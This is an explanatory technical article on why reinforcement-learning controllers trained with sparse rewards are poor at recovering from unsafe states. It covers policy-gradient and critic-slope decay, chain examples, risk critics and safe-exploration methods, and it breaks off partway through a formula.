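# Recovery from unsafe states in reinforcement learning under sparse rewards

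## Background on rewards, critics and unsafe states

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well things went. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. Engineers use these methods for robots that walk, grasp and steer. In many such tasks the reward is zero nearly all the time, so the controller learns little about states that lie off its usual route to the goal. Some of those states are dangerous, such as when a walking robot has begun to tip or a vehicle is approaching a wall too fast. Recovery means getting out of such a state or carrying on after an accident, and controllers that learn from rare rewards are often bad at it.

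### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) defines such a process by six parts: a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule for choosing actions that gives either a probability for each action in each state or a single action for each state.

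As an example, a cart on a cliff top is at distance $x$ from the edge and rolls towards it at speed $v$, so the state is the pair $(x,v)$. The action $a$ is the cart's acceleration away from the edge. The motor can supply at most 1 unit, so $a=1$ is full braking. The goal is in the direction away from the cliff, and the cart needs 500 steps to reach it. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, including going over the edge, which ends the episode (a single attempt).

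The quantity to maximise is the return, a discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, a reward counts for less the later it arrives. In an example from Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning*, with $\gamma=0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route has the higher return. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the episode stops at each step. A controller that acts ten times a second with $\gamma=0.95$ then has a horizon of about 20 steps, or two seconds.

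The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the policy $\pi$ makes every choice. Its companion for actions is

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_0 \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right],$$

the expected return when the controller takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on. On a real problem nobody knows $Q_\pi$ in advance. Engineers fit an approximation to it, usually a neural network, and call that the critic. (Some critics estimate $V_\pi$ instead, but a critic that is to compare actions has to estimate $Q_\pi$.)

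The fitting relies on a recursion, the Bellman equation. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_\pi(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the policy's next action. A Bellman backup computes the right-hand side from the current estimate and puts the result on the left. Each backup spreads the influence of a reward one step further back from the place where the controller earned it.

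Murphy gives an example with five squares in a row. Entering either end square ends the episode, and entering one of them, the goal, gives a reward of 1. A controller starts in the middle square and plays perfectly after its first move. With $\gamma=0$, both directions score 0, since neither first move gives an immediate reward. With $\gamma=1$, both score 1, since the controller can still reach the goal after a wrong turn. With $\gamma=0.9$, the step towards the goal scores 0.9 and the step away scores about 0.73. The scores for $\gamma=1$ are accurate, but they give the controller no basis for choosing a direction from the middle square.

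Actor-critic training fits a policy (the actor) and a critic side by side. After each step the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

which is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation on one observed transition, and it shifts the critic to shrink that gap. It then shifts the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns high scores.

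### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward is sparse when it is non-zero only at rare events, such as reaching the goal or failing. A dense reward varies from step to step. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) gives both a sparse and a dense reward for a task in which a simulated robot hand turns an egg-shaped object. The sparse reward is 1 when the egg is within 0.01 units of the target position and 0.1 radians of the target angle, and 0 otherwise. The dense reward is minus the sum of the distance and the angular error, so every small improvement increases it.

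Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) quantify reward sparsity in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*. They represent the decision process as a graph whose edges are transitions, and define reward density as the fraction of edges with a reward above the base rate, which is typically zero. A task has sparse rewards if its density is positive but far below 1, though they set no threshold. Their measure also ignores penalties, which is a drawback for safety work, where a rare failure signal may be the only reward signal.

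Many engineers deliberately choose sparse rewards because they are easy to specify. For example, an engineer can check whether a cart arrived without defining good driving at every moment. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) cites ten recent works in robotics that rely on sparse outcome rewards alone. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) make the same choice for failures. They label each state as a violation or not, because yes-or-no labels are "easier to provide than shaped costs".

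A sparse reward is also hard to get wrong. A hand-written dense reward carries its designer's guesses about how to do the task, and training will maximise the guesses. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, warns that poorly crafted ones can lead to unintended behaviour and to reward hacking, in which the controller collects reward without doing the job. For the robot-arm tasks in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the dense rewards pay for moving the gripper to the object and the object to its target. They speed up learning, use information that the controller otherwise lacks, and risk a worse final policy. Writing a good one takes expertise: the dense rewards in the robot benchmarks that *R^2E* (2026) uses come from the researchers who designed the environments. (Reward shaping, the practice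 of adding such terms to a sparse reward, has a version that provably leaves the best policy unchanged.)

A sparse reward can be hard to misspecify and still be incomplete. The cart's reward has no term for the edge, so a cart that falls off earns 0, the same as a cart that idles in place forever. The reward discourages falling only because a fallen cart can no longer reach the goal.

Sparse rewards slow learning, and how much depends heavily on how often the controller succeeds before training. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation under both kinds of reward. The sparse reward was −1 per step and +100 at the target. Training was slower with it, but final performance was the same. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a much worse case, in which a video-generating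 model received a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle and 0 otherwise. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised its success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%, but on a harder puzzle called FlowFree the rate went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

Researchers can sometimes keep the sparse reward and change the training data instead. *RoboBallet* (2025), a system that plans the motions of several robots at once, uses hindsight experience replay, which adds an altered copy of each failed episode. In the copy, the targets are at points the robots did reach, so the episode counts as a success. This worked about as well as a well-tuned shaped reward. The method suits tasks where any point could have been the target. It is less clear how it would help a cart at a cliff edge, since nobody would set falling as a goal.

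Rare rewards alone don't make a task hard either. Molinghen and Lenaerts took a graph with 101 transitions, three of which give a reward, and removed up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the reward density from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, but a random explorer found the exit less often. They also trained a team of agents that had to cross laser beams on the way out, and gave a bonus for each crossing either immediately or up to four steps later. The reward density was the same in every case, but shorter delays led to better policies. The cart receives its reward 500 steps after braking at the edge.

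### Policy gradient and critic slope

Two different derivatives go by the name of "gradient" in this field, and they are easy to mix up.

The policy gradient is the derivative of the expected return with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside it. In the form that Agarwal and colleagues give,

$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\; Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\right].$$

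The average is over the states the policy visits, with earlier visits weighted more, and over the actions it takes there. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make action $a$ more likely. Weighting it by the score $Q$ makes high-scoring actions more likely at the expense of the others. The training algorithm takes a small step in the resulting direction, collects fresh experience and repeats. The policy gradient is used only during training.

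The critic slope is the derivative of the critic with respect to the action, $\nabla_a Q(s,a)$, at a particular state and action. If the cart is at $x=10$, rolling at $v=3$ and braking at $a=0.4$, a positive slope means that braking slightly harder would raise the score. The slope exists only where actions vary continuously, as braking force does, and not where the agent chooses between "left" and "right".

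During training the critic slope can serve to improve the actor. For a policy that names a single action, $a=\mu_\theta(s)$, Murphy gives the rule

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected return. This is the chain rule at work. Let the cart's policy be $a=\theta v$, so that it brakes in proportion to its speed, and let the critic slope at $v=3$ be 0.02. A small increase in $\theta$ increases the braking there by three times as much, and the state contributes $3\times0.02=0.06$ to the average. In this family of algorithms the critic slope is thus an ingredient of the policy gradient, which goes some way to explain the confusion.

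The slope remains available after training, when $\theta$ no longer changes. A separate piece of software, a run-time corrector, can take the action that the policy proposes and move it a little way uphill,

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size, before the motors receive it. The corrector alters this one action and leaves the policy as it was. If the critic measures risk instead of reward, the sign flips and the corrector moves downhill.

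The formula from Agarwal and colleagues uses only the critic's scores for actions the policy tried, and never differentiates the critic. But a corrector does differentiate it, so the critic's slope must be accurate near the proposed action, and a network can fit the scores fairly well while its slopes are badly wrong. Murphy calls the slope more informative than a scalar reward because it has a component for every dimension of the action, though this is an advantage only if the slope is accurate.

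Adding to $Q$ any amount that depends only on the state leaves both derivatives unchanged, because they depend only on how $Q$ differs between actions. A critic may therefore correctly assign a low value to the cart's state without indicating which actions would lead out of it.

### Three things called recovery

Writers on robot learning use the word "recovery" for at least three things, and a method for one may do nothing for another.

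*Turning back* means leaving a dangerous state before any failure has happened. The cart brakes, stops short of the edge and reverses. From doomed states, no amount of braking is enough. Thananjeyan and colleagues mainly use recovery in this sense. In their example, a robot takes a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, somebody has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back before the robot can go on learning. They train a second controller, the recovery policy, to steer the robot back to where the estimated risk is low. Earlier work had trained reset policies, which return the robot all the way to its starting conditions. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a full reset can be impractical or inefficient, so their recovery policy aims for a nearby safe state instead.

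*Getting up* means resuming after a failure that does not end the episode. For example, a legged robot that falls on its back has to stand again. Because the episode continues, the robot gathers experience of lying on the ground, which its controller can learn from. The cart's episode ends when it goes over the edge, so its controller gets no experience from beyond that point. Thananjeyan and colleagues likewise end every episode at the first violation.

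*Action correction* means changing a single proposed action. For example, the cart's policy proposes $a=0.2$, but the motor gets $a=1$. A corrector can follow the critic slope, or it can discard the proposal, as Thananjeyan and colleagues do. At every step, their algorithm estimates the discounted probability of a future violation given the proposed action. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot executes an action from the recovery policy instead. A series of such replacements can add up to turning back, but a corrector that makes each action only slightly safer than the one proposed may still brake too gently to stop the cart in time.

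## Why a distant reward gives little gradient, and why recovery suffers

A sparse reward can stall learning in two ways. The policy gradient is close to zero if the policy hardly ever reaches the reward. The critic's slope is also close to zero when the reward is many steps ahead, even if the policy always reaches it. A controller that has to recover is likely to have both problems, because it is off its usual route and further from the goal than usual.

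### A chain with the reward at the far end

Agarwal and colleagues use a small decision process to prove that the policy gradient can vanish. The process is a row of $H+2$ states numbered $s_0$ to $s_{H+1}$. The controller starts in $s_0$, where its only action leads to $s_1$. Each of the states $s_1$ to $s_H$ offers four actions: $a_1$ moves the controller one state to the right, and the other three move it one state to the left. In the last state, the controller stays put and earns a reward of 1 at every step. All other rewards are 0. The discount factor is $\gamma=H/(H+1)$, which gives a horizon of $H+1$ steps, about the length of the chain. The reward is therefore still significant after discounting if the controller walks straight to it.

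The policy's parameters are simply its action probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues assume that all of them are positive and that $a_1$ has a probability below 1/4 in every state. This is an ordinary place to start. Among four actions, at least one has a probability of 1/4 or less, and before training it may well be the useful one. Under these assumptions,

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0)\right\| \le \left(\tfrac13\right)^{H/4}
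\quad\text{and}\quad
V^*(s_0)-V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0) \ge \frac{H+1}{8}-\frac{(H+1)^2}{3^H},$$

where $V^*$ is the value under the best policy. For $H=100$ the gradient is at most about $1.2\times10^{-12}$, while the policy falls short of the best return by at least 12.6. The 12.6 is conservative: the best policy earns about 37 and the policies in question earn practically nothing, so the true shortfall is about 37. (As stated, the proposition covers the first derivative only for $H$ above about 560, but a sharper inequality inside its proof covers $H=100$.)

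The powers of 3 arise because a policy that chooses $a_1$ with probability exactly 1/4 follows a random walk that moves left three times as often as right. From $s_1$, its chance of reaching the far end before returning to $s_0$ is $2/(3^{H+1}-1)$, or about $1.3\times10^{-48}$ for $H=100$. The derivative of the return with respect to the probability of one action is proportional to the time the policy spends in that state multiplied by the score $Q$ of the action. The scores are tiny near the start, where the policy spends much of its time. With each state further to the right, the scores rise by a factor of about three, but the time falls by about the same factor, so their product is tiny all along the chain.

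This result is for the exact gradient, with no sampling noise. A real training run estimates the gradient from episodes, and on this chain the estimate would be exactly zero until the first success, which in practice would never come. The higher derivatives are also exponentially small, up to an order that grows roughly as $H/\log H$, so methods that use curvature to escape flat spots don't help. An engineer who took a small gradient as a sign that training had finished would accept a policy that almost never reaches the reward.

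Other algorithms, however, solve the chain easily. Agarwal and colleagues point to E³ and R-MAX, which record the actions they have tried in each state and seek out the untried ones. With $H=100$ there are only about 400 actions to try, and the number of steps such algorithms need grows polynomially with $H$. The proposition concerns methods that follow the policy gradient, and even among these the natural policy gradient is an exception. It rescales each update to cancel the effect of how often the policy visits each state. With exact gradients it comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ updates, about 20,400 for $H=100$ and $\epsilon=1$. But exact gradients require exact scores near the far end, and a controller that never goes there cannot estimate them from experience.

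The bound also depends on every episode starting at $s_0$. If episodes start all along the chain, some begin right next to the reward, and the exponential bound no longer applies. The number of updates in Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee for plain gradient ascent then grows only polynomially with $H$. The guarantee is still very loose, since with $H=100$ and evenly spread starts, it ensures a return within 1 of the best only after about $4\times10^{19}$ updates. Engineers also vary the starting states when they train robots to get up.

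### How far the result extends

Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove a bound that covers sparse rewards in general. They assume that under every policy the probability of a positive reward at any step, with early steps weighted more, is at most $\varepsilon$. They also assume that no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ and that $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is never longer than $\kappa$. Then

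$$\left\|\nabla_\theta J\right\| \le \frac{\varepsilon R_{\max}\,\kappa}{1-\gamma},$$

which goes to zero with $\varepsilon$. This holds in any environment, but it is a weaker result than the one for the chain, because "every policy" includes the best one. If even the best policy rarely sees a reward, its return is at most $\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound shrinks only in step with what there is to gain. For the cart on the cliff, 500 steps from its goal with $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.00007 and the bound comes to about $0.007\kappa$. The best return is also about 0.007. On the chain, the gradient is below $10^{-11}$ with a return of 37 to be had.

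Cho and Tran's experiments give some practical support to the idea that the true gradient is a poor guide. Cho and Tran train several exploratory copies of a policy on artificial rewards for spreading out through the environment, then use the copies' gradients to update the original. On nine sparse-reward tasks, mostly mazes, this method had the best final performance in seven, and one or two other methods did about as well in the remaining two. Surprisingly, switching back to the true gradient once rewards had begun to arrive made the results worse. Cho and Tran suggest that the two gradients lead towards different policies, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of a vanishing gradient.

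Language models trained on outcome-only rewards face a related problem. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyse a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network such models use. The network receives a starting symbol and a list of $L$ operations to apply in order. It earns 1 if its final symbol is right and 0 otherwise. It can already carry out any single operation, but it must learn which one comes next. With $n$ possible symbols, the untrained network gets the answer right about once in $n$ attempts. When $L$ exceeds a critical length, the gradient near this starting point is exponentially small in $L$, at most of order $n^{-cL}$ for some positive constant $c$.

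Here, unlike in the chain, the reward does arrive through lucky guesses, but a lucky guess gives almost no information about which steps were right. Training on the correct symbol at every intermediate step removes this problem. So does training on a mixture of short and long problems if the lengths increase gradually, because mastering one length makes a slightly greater one learnable. If the jumps between lengths are large, the reward on the next length stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a model on multiplication, with steady progress when the numbers of digits were closely spaced and long stalls when they were widely spaced. Their proofs cover a single attention layer with the rest of the network frozen, so they explain a mechanism but don't predict when a particular large model will stall. The mechanism would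 be consistent with the video-generating model's improvement on mazes but not on FlowFree.

In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, So, Yu and colleagues (2026) study tasks in which the only aim is to avoid failing. They also use a chain of $H$ states as an illustration. In each state, one action moves the controller on and the other ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reaching the end gives 0. An untrained controller fails almost at once, so it gets a signal without having to reach a distant reward. But for a policy that chooses the right action half the time, with $\gamma=0.99$, So and colleagues compute that the variance of a gradient estimated from one episode increases with $H$.

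Their formulas also give the mean of that estimate. For $H=2$, the mean and standard deviation are both 1. For chains of 20 states or more, the mean is about 0.04 and the standard deviation about 2.7, so it takes about 4,800 episodes of averaging to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. That is still far fewer than the $10^{48}$ attempts that the other chain would take. When one controller trains on several such chains with equal numbers of episodes, the longest has the noisiest gradient, and So and colleagues expect it to improve the most slowly.

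### Sparse tasks that are easy anyway

Many sparse tasks require far less experience than the worst case. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tabulated every state of 155 deterministic benchmark tasks, including shortened Atari games and grid mazes, to compute exact values. A deterministic task can require about $T\cdot A^T/2$ steps of experience, where $A$ is the number of actions and $T$ the length of an episode, because only one of the $A^T$ action sequences may lead to a reward. Practical algorithms often need far fewer steps.

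To find out why, Laidlaw and colleagues computed the scores $Q$ of a policy that acts entirely at random. Always taking the action with the highest score was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The *effective horizon* extends this observation. It is roughly the number of steps an algorithm must search exhaustively to find the best next action, if it scores each possible continuation by playing on at random. It also depends on how many random continuations the algorithm needs for a reliable score. In the chain of Agarwal and colleagues, for example, one step of search would be enough if the scores were exact, because moving right scores higher than moving left even under the random policy. But near the start the difference is of order $3^{-H}$,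 too small to detect with any feasible number of random continuations. A sparse task has a short effective horizon if a good first move noticeably raises the chance that random play reaches the reward. On the 155 tasks, sample-size bounds based on the effective horizon tracked the performance of PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, better than earlier bounds did.

This is encouraging for reaching the goal, but it has little bearing on recovery. Each task has a fixed starting state, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that in a deterministic task a controller can simply learn a sequence of actions. A controller that had memorised 500 accelerations for a cart would reach the goal every time if nothing disturbed the cart. After a gust of wind, the remaining actions would no longer suit the cart's position, and the controller could not correct for that.

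### The critic slope fades with distance

Suppose now that the policy is perfect and the reward is 1 on reaching the goal. If the goal is $d$ steps away, the optimal value is $\gamma^d$. (If the first step is not discounted it is $\gamma^{d-1}$, which makes little difference here.) Treating $d$ as continuous, the value changes with distance at the rate

$$\left|\frac{\partial V^*}{\partial d}\right| = \gamma^d\,|\ln\gamma|.$$

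If braking harder shortens the rest of the journey by $c$ steps per unit of braking, the critic's slope with respect to braking is $c\,\gamma^d|\ln\gamma|$.

| Steps to goal | Value, $\gamma=0.99$ | Slope, $\gamma=0.99$ | Value, $\gamma=0.998$ | Slope, $\gamma=0.998$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.004 | 0.82 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.00007 | 0.37 | 0.0007 |

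With $\gamma=0.99$, the slope at 500 steps is less than a hundredth of the slope at 10. For the cart near the edge, stopping in time is worth 0.0066 and going over is worth 0, so a perfect critic's values for survival and destruction would differ by less than one per cent of the reward.

Raising $\gamma$ helps up to a point. At distance $d$, the slope $\gamma^d|\ln\gamma|$ is largest when $|\ln\gamma|=1/d$, where it equals $1/(ed)$. At 500 steps the best choice is $\gamma\approx0.998$, and the slope is still only 0.0007. This choice also flattens the critic near the goal, where the slope at 10 steps drops from 0.009 to 0.002. No discount factor gives a steep slope everywhere, because the value can rise by at most 1 over the whole journey, which averages to 0.002 per step over 500 steps.

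A small slope does harm when the critic's error has a larger one. If the critic were exact, its slope would point the right way however small it was, and the training algorithm could scale it up. Suppose instead that the error ripples with distance, with an amplitude of 0.001 and a full wave every 20 steps. The average squared error is then 0.0000005, which most engineers would call an excellent fit, but the ripple adds a false slope of up to $2\pi\times0.001/20\approx0.0003$. At 10 steps from the goal, the true slope is about 30 times as large, so the ripple is harmless. At 500 steps, the false slope can be nearly five times the true one, and the critic's slope has the wrong sign in about 43% of states. In those states, a run-time corrector would push the action the wrong way. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 would not help if, as is likely, the errors grew by the same factor.

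The evidence is mixed on whether real critics are accurate enough. For rare failures, So and colleagues raise the same worry. If failure lies many steps ahead, its discounted value can become so small that an approximate value function classifies an unsafe state as safe. They compared a value function with a classifier trained directly to predict failure on a simulated car, and the two worked about equally well. They still expect the problem to matter on tasks where failure takes longer to occur.

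### Why recovery suffers more than the task itself

So far, nothing in the argument singles out dangerous states. The case that a sparse reward is especially bad for recovery needs further premises, and another formula from Agarwal and colleagues shows where they come in. Give the policy one parameter $\theta_{s,a}$ for each state and action, and let the probability of an action be proportional to $\exp(\theta_{s,a})$. Then

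$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;w(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A(s,a).$$

Here $w(s)$ is the share of its time that the policy spends in state $s$, with earlier steps weighted more. The advantage $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ measures how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average choice. Because the factors multiply, several small ones make the update very small. Suppose the cart spends a ten-thousandth as much time near the edge as on its route, is a tenth as likely to choose the useful action there, and gains a tenth as much from it. The update towards braking is then a millionth the size of a typical update on the route. In a neural network the states share parameters, so training on the route can also improve or worsen braking at the edge.

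The best-supported premise is that a trained policy spends little time in dangerous states. So and colleagues compared several training methods that used the same algorithm and reward and differed only in how they chose starting conditions. In one task, a simulated car has to get through a tight gap, and starts that require it to overtake to do so are extremely rare. In another, a one-legged hopping robot starts over a gap between two platforms and needs a recovery manoeuvre to avoid falling through. A comparison method that picks starts on which several critics disagree failed in both situations. So and colleagues' own method, which seeks out starts that the controller has not yet solved, gave the rare overtaking starts far more practice and eventually devoted a third of its samples to the gap between the platforms. Its controllers stayed safe in both situations, which shows that these states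 were recoverable and strongly suggests that the comparison method failed for lack of practice. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, a standard aid to exploration, helped only slightly in the car task.

Early training data contain many dangerous states. A robot learning to walk, for example, falls constantly. But recovering earns the controller no reward at this stage, because it cannot yet do its ordinary task. By the time it can, it seldom enters dangerous states and so has few chances to learn to recover from them.

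It may be correct for a policy to neglect recovery. The return weights each state by how often the policy visits it, so poor behaviour in a state that comes up once in a million steps barely lowers the return. If the controller will meet the same conditions in use as in training, and the reward reflects how bad failure really is, there is little to fix. Recovery becomes a problem when either assumption is false, for example because the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, or because a fall that loses the simulated robot a reward of 1 destroys the real one.

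Ending the episode at the first failure, as So and colleagues do, also makes recovery harder to learn. It prevents an agent from learning to get up after a fall, but interferes less with learning to turn back before one. The cart can learn to brake without ever reaching the bottom of the cliff, because the states it needs to practise in come before the edge. But it gets less practice, because a failed attempt ends the episode and the cart has to find its way back to the edge before it can try again.

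Failure can be the most useful signal available if the reward registers it. Suppose the cart is two steps from the edge and will receive −1 for going over. The gap in value between stopping and falling then grows from 0.0066 to about 0.99, or 150 times. The penalty is still a sparse reward, but it is close when the cart is in danger. This seriously weakens any argument that sparse rewards as such ruin recovery. The argument applies best to rewards given only for success, like the cart's original one. However, the penalty only encourages the cart to stop at the edge, and returning to the route still depends on the distant goal.

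The longer way back from an unsafe state explains less of the difficulty of recovery than it seems to, at least as far as discounting goes. With $\gamma=0.99$, a state 100 steps from the goal has a slope of 0.0037. If the controller needs 50 extra steps to regain its route, the slope falls by about 40%, to 0.0022. In some tasks the unsafe state is close to the goal, as when a robot hand is about to drop an object just above its target.

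The way back to the route matters more than the distance to the goal because the controller has to discover it. If recovery takes ten correct actions in a row and the controller finds each with probability 1/4, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. The 500 steps from the route to the goal do not reduce these odds, because the controller can already complete them. The findings of Huang and colleagues suggest, by analogy, that the controller could learn to recover from small deviations first and then from larger ones. That would require deviations of every size in the training data, so a cart that is always either safely on its route or already skidding at the edge could not learn this way.

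The critic is trained only on states that the controller visited. Elsewhere its output is an extrapolation, and nothing in the training corrects its slope. Bellman backups can spread errors to familiar states, because their targets may include the critic's estimates for unfamiliar next states. Since the true slope far from the goal is tiny, a slight error in the extrapolation can give the estimated slope the wrong sign.

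Extrapolation can still be accurate. A cart moves at a speed of 3 much as it does at 2, so a network that has learned the effect of braking at one speed may well predict it correctly at the other. Extrapolation is most likely to fail where the dynamics change abruptly, as when a tyre loses its grip or a foot leaves the ground, and machines often get into danger this way. A false slope also matters less for PPO and similar methods, which use the critic's scores but not its slope. Engineers can check the premise by measuring how flat a trained critic is in the states where a robot fails to recover.

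## Recoverable states, doomed states and learned measures of danger

A robot may fail to recover because its controller never learned how, or because recovery is no longer possible from its current state. Better training of the controller helps only in the first case. Engineers can rarely calculate which states of a real machine are recoverable, so they train a critic to estimate this. Some of these critics give nearly the same value to neighboring states where differences in value would be most useful to the controller, and distance from the goal is not the cause.

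### Sorting the cart's states

The failure set contains the states that count as failures. For the cart on the cliff top, it is every state with $x<0$. A doomed state is not yet a failure, but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour towards a wall one metre away. A recoverable state lies outside the region where engineers trust the normal policy, but some sequence of actions leads back to that region.

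With full braking, $a=1$, the cart needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop. At $v=4$ that is 8 units, so the cart is doomed at $x=6$ even though it is still on firm ground. At $x=10$ it can stop with 2 units to spare and then reverse. If engineers trust the normal policy only at speeds below 2, for example, then $x=10$, $v=4$ is a recoverable state.

A set of states is control-invariant if, from any state in it, the controller can keep the system inside it forever. The sets relevant to safety contain no failures, and the cart has many of them. One consists of the states in which the cart stands still on the cliff top. Another consists of the states with $x\ge v^2$, because braking at 0.5 stops the cart within a distance of $v^2$. The largest such set contains every state from which the controller can avoid failure. For a cart rolling towards the edge, these are the states with $x\ge v^2/2$. Any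 state outside the set is either doomed or already a failure.

Being in the largest set does not guarantee that the agent can resume its task. A robot wedged in a ditch may be able to avoid failure forever and still never get back to its task. This difference does not arise for the cart, which can always reverse once it has stopped. Whether a state is doomed also depends on the machine and its surroundings. If wet ground limits braking to 0.5, the cart at $x=10$, $v=4$ needs 16 units to stop and is doomed. A critic that receives only $x$ and $v$ gets the same input on wet and dry ground, so it can at best estimate the probability that the state is doomed.

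### Risk critics

A risk critic estimates the discounted probability of a future failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one from a label $I(s)$ that is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. Its Bellman equation is

$$Q_{\text{risk}}^\pi(s,a) = I(s) + \bigl(1-I(s)\bigr)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}^\pi(s',a')\right],$$

where the policy $\pi$ chooses the next action $a'$. In a failed state the value is 1. In any other state it is $\gamma$ times the expected value one step later, so a certain failure $k$ steps ahead scores $\gamma^k$. Training works as it does for an ordinary critic.

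Srinivasan and colleagues use the critic to screen actions. At each step, the algorithm samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and chooses among the rest in proportion to their probabilities under the policy. If none remain, the robot executes the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk. (Thananjeyan and colleagues switch to a recovery policy instead.) The critic learns on an easier version of the task, in a setting where failures do little harm. During this stage, the robot picks actions just below the threshold, since these are the most informative about where danger begins. It then learns the harder task with the critic in place.

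In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot that could walk at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, and a controller without the risk critic fell about three times as often. In another experiment, an agent had to get past two lava pits with a narrow bridge between them while noise disturbed its movements. With a threshold of 0.05 it went the long way round, and with 0.2 it took the bridge. In a third, a robot hand learned to turn a cube, and the critic made it too cautious. The hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but a controller without the critic turned it better.

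Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the failure probability stays below the threshold throughout training, under several assumptions. One is that the critic is exact. Another is that every state outside the failure set has an action that can lead to another state outside it. In effect, this rules out doomed states, or at least those where failure is certain. The cart violates this assumption if it acts ten times per unit of time, because at $x=0.3$ and $v=4$ it goes over the edge at the next step whatever it does. The experiments did not depend on the proof.

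A robot may be destroyed if its risk critic underestimates danger, whereas overestimates make it too cautious. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains the critic to overestimate risk. An added term in the training objective raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers that of actions in the recorded data, which makes untried actions look riskier. On simulated driving, pushing and walking tasks, this cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Some failures remained even when the permitted failure rate was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. A critic that starts with only a yes-or-no label for failure needs examples of failure to learn from.

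### Errors in both directions

Later evidence supports this caution. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, studied cost critics, which estimate the discounted sum of future costs. (A risk critic is a cost critic whose only cost is a 1 at the failure that ends the episode.) In two standard algorithms, they compared the critics' estimates with the true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes under the same policy, and found that the estimates were consistently too low during training.

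The underestimation comes from selection, because an algorithm that looks for the action with the lowest estimated risk tends to find one whose estimate is too low. Suppose that 100 actions all carry a true risk of 0.1, and that the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the 100 estimates will then be about 0.05 on average. The robots in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' experiments select actions this way, sampling up to 100 and executing the one with the lowest estimate. Bellman backups then pass the low estimates on to earlier states.

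Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them:

$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\xi}{d_i^2+\xi}},$$

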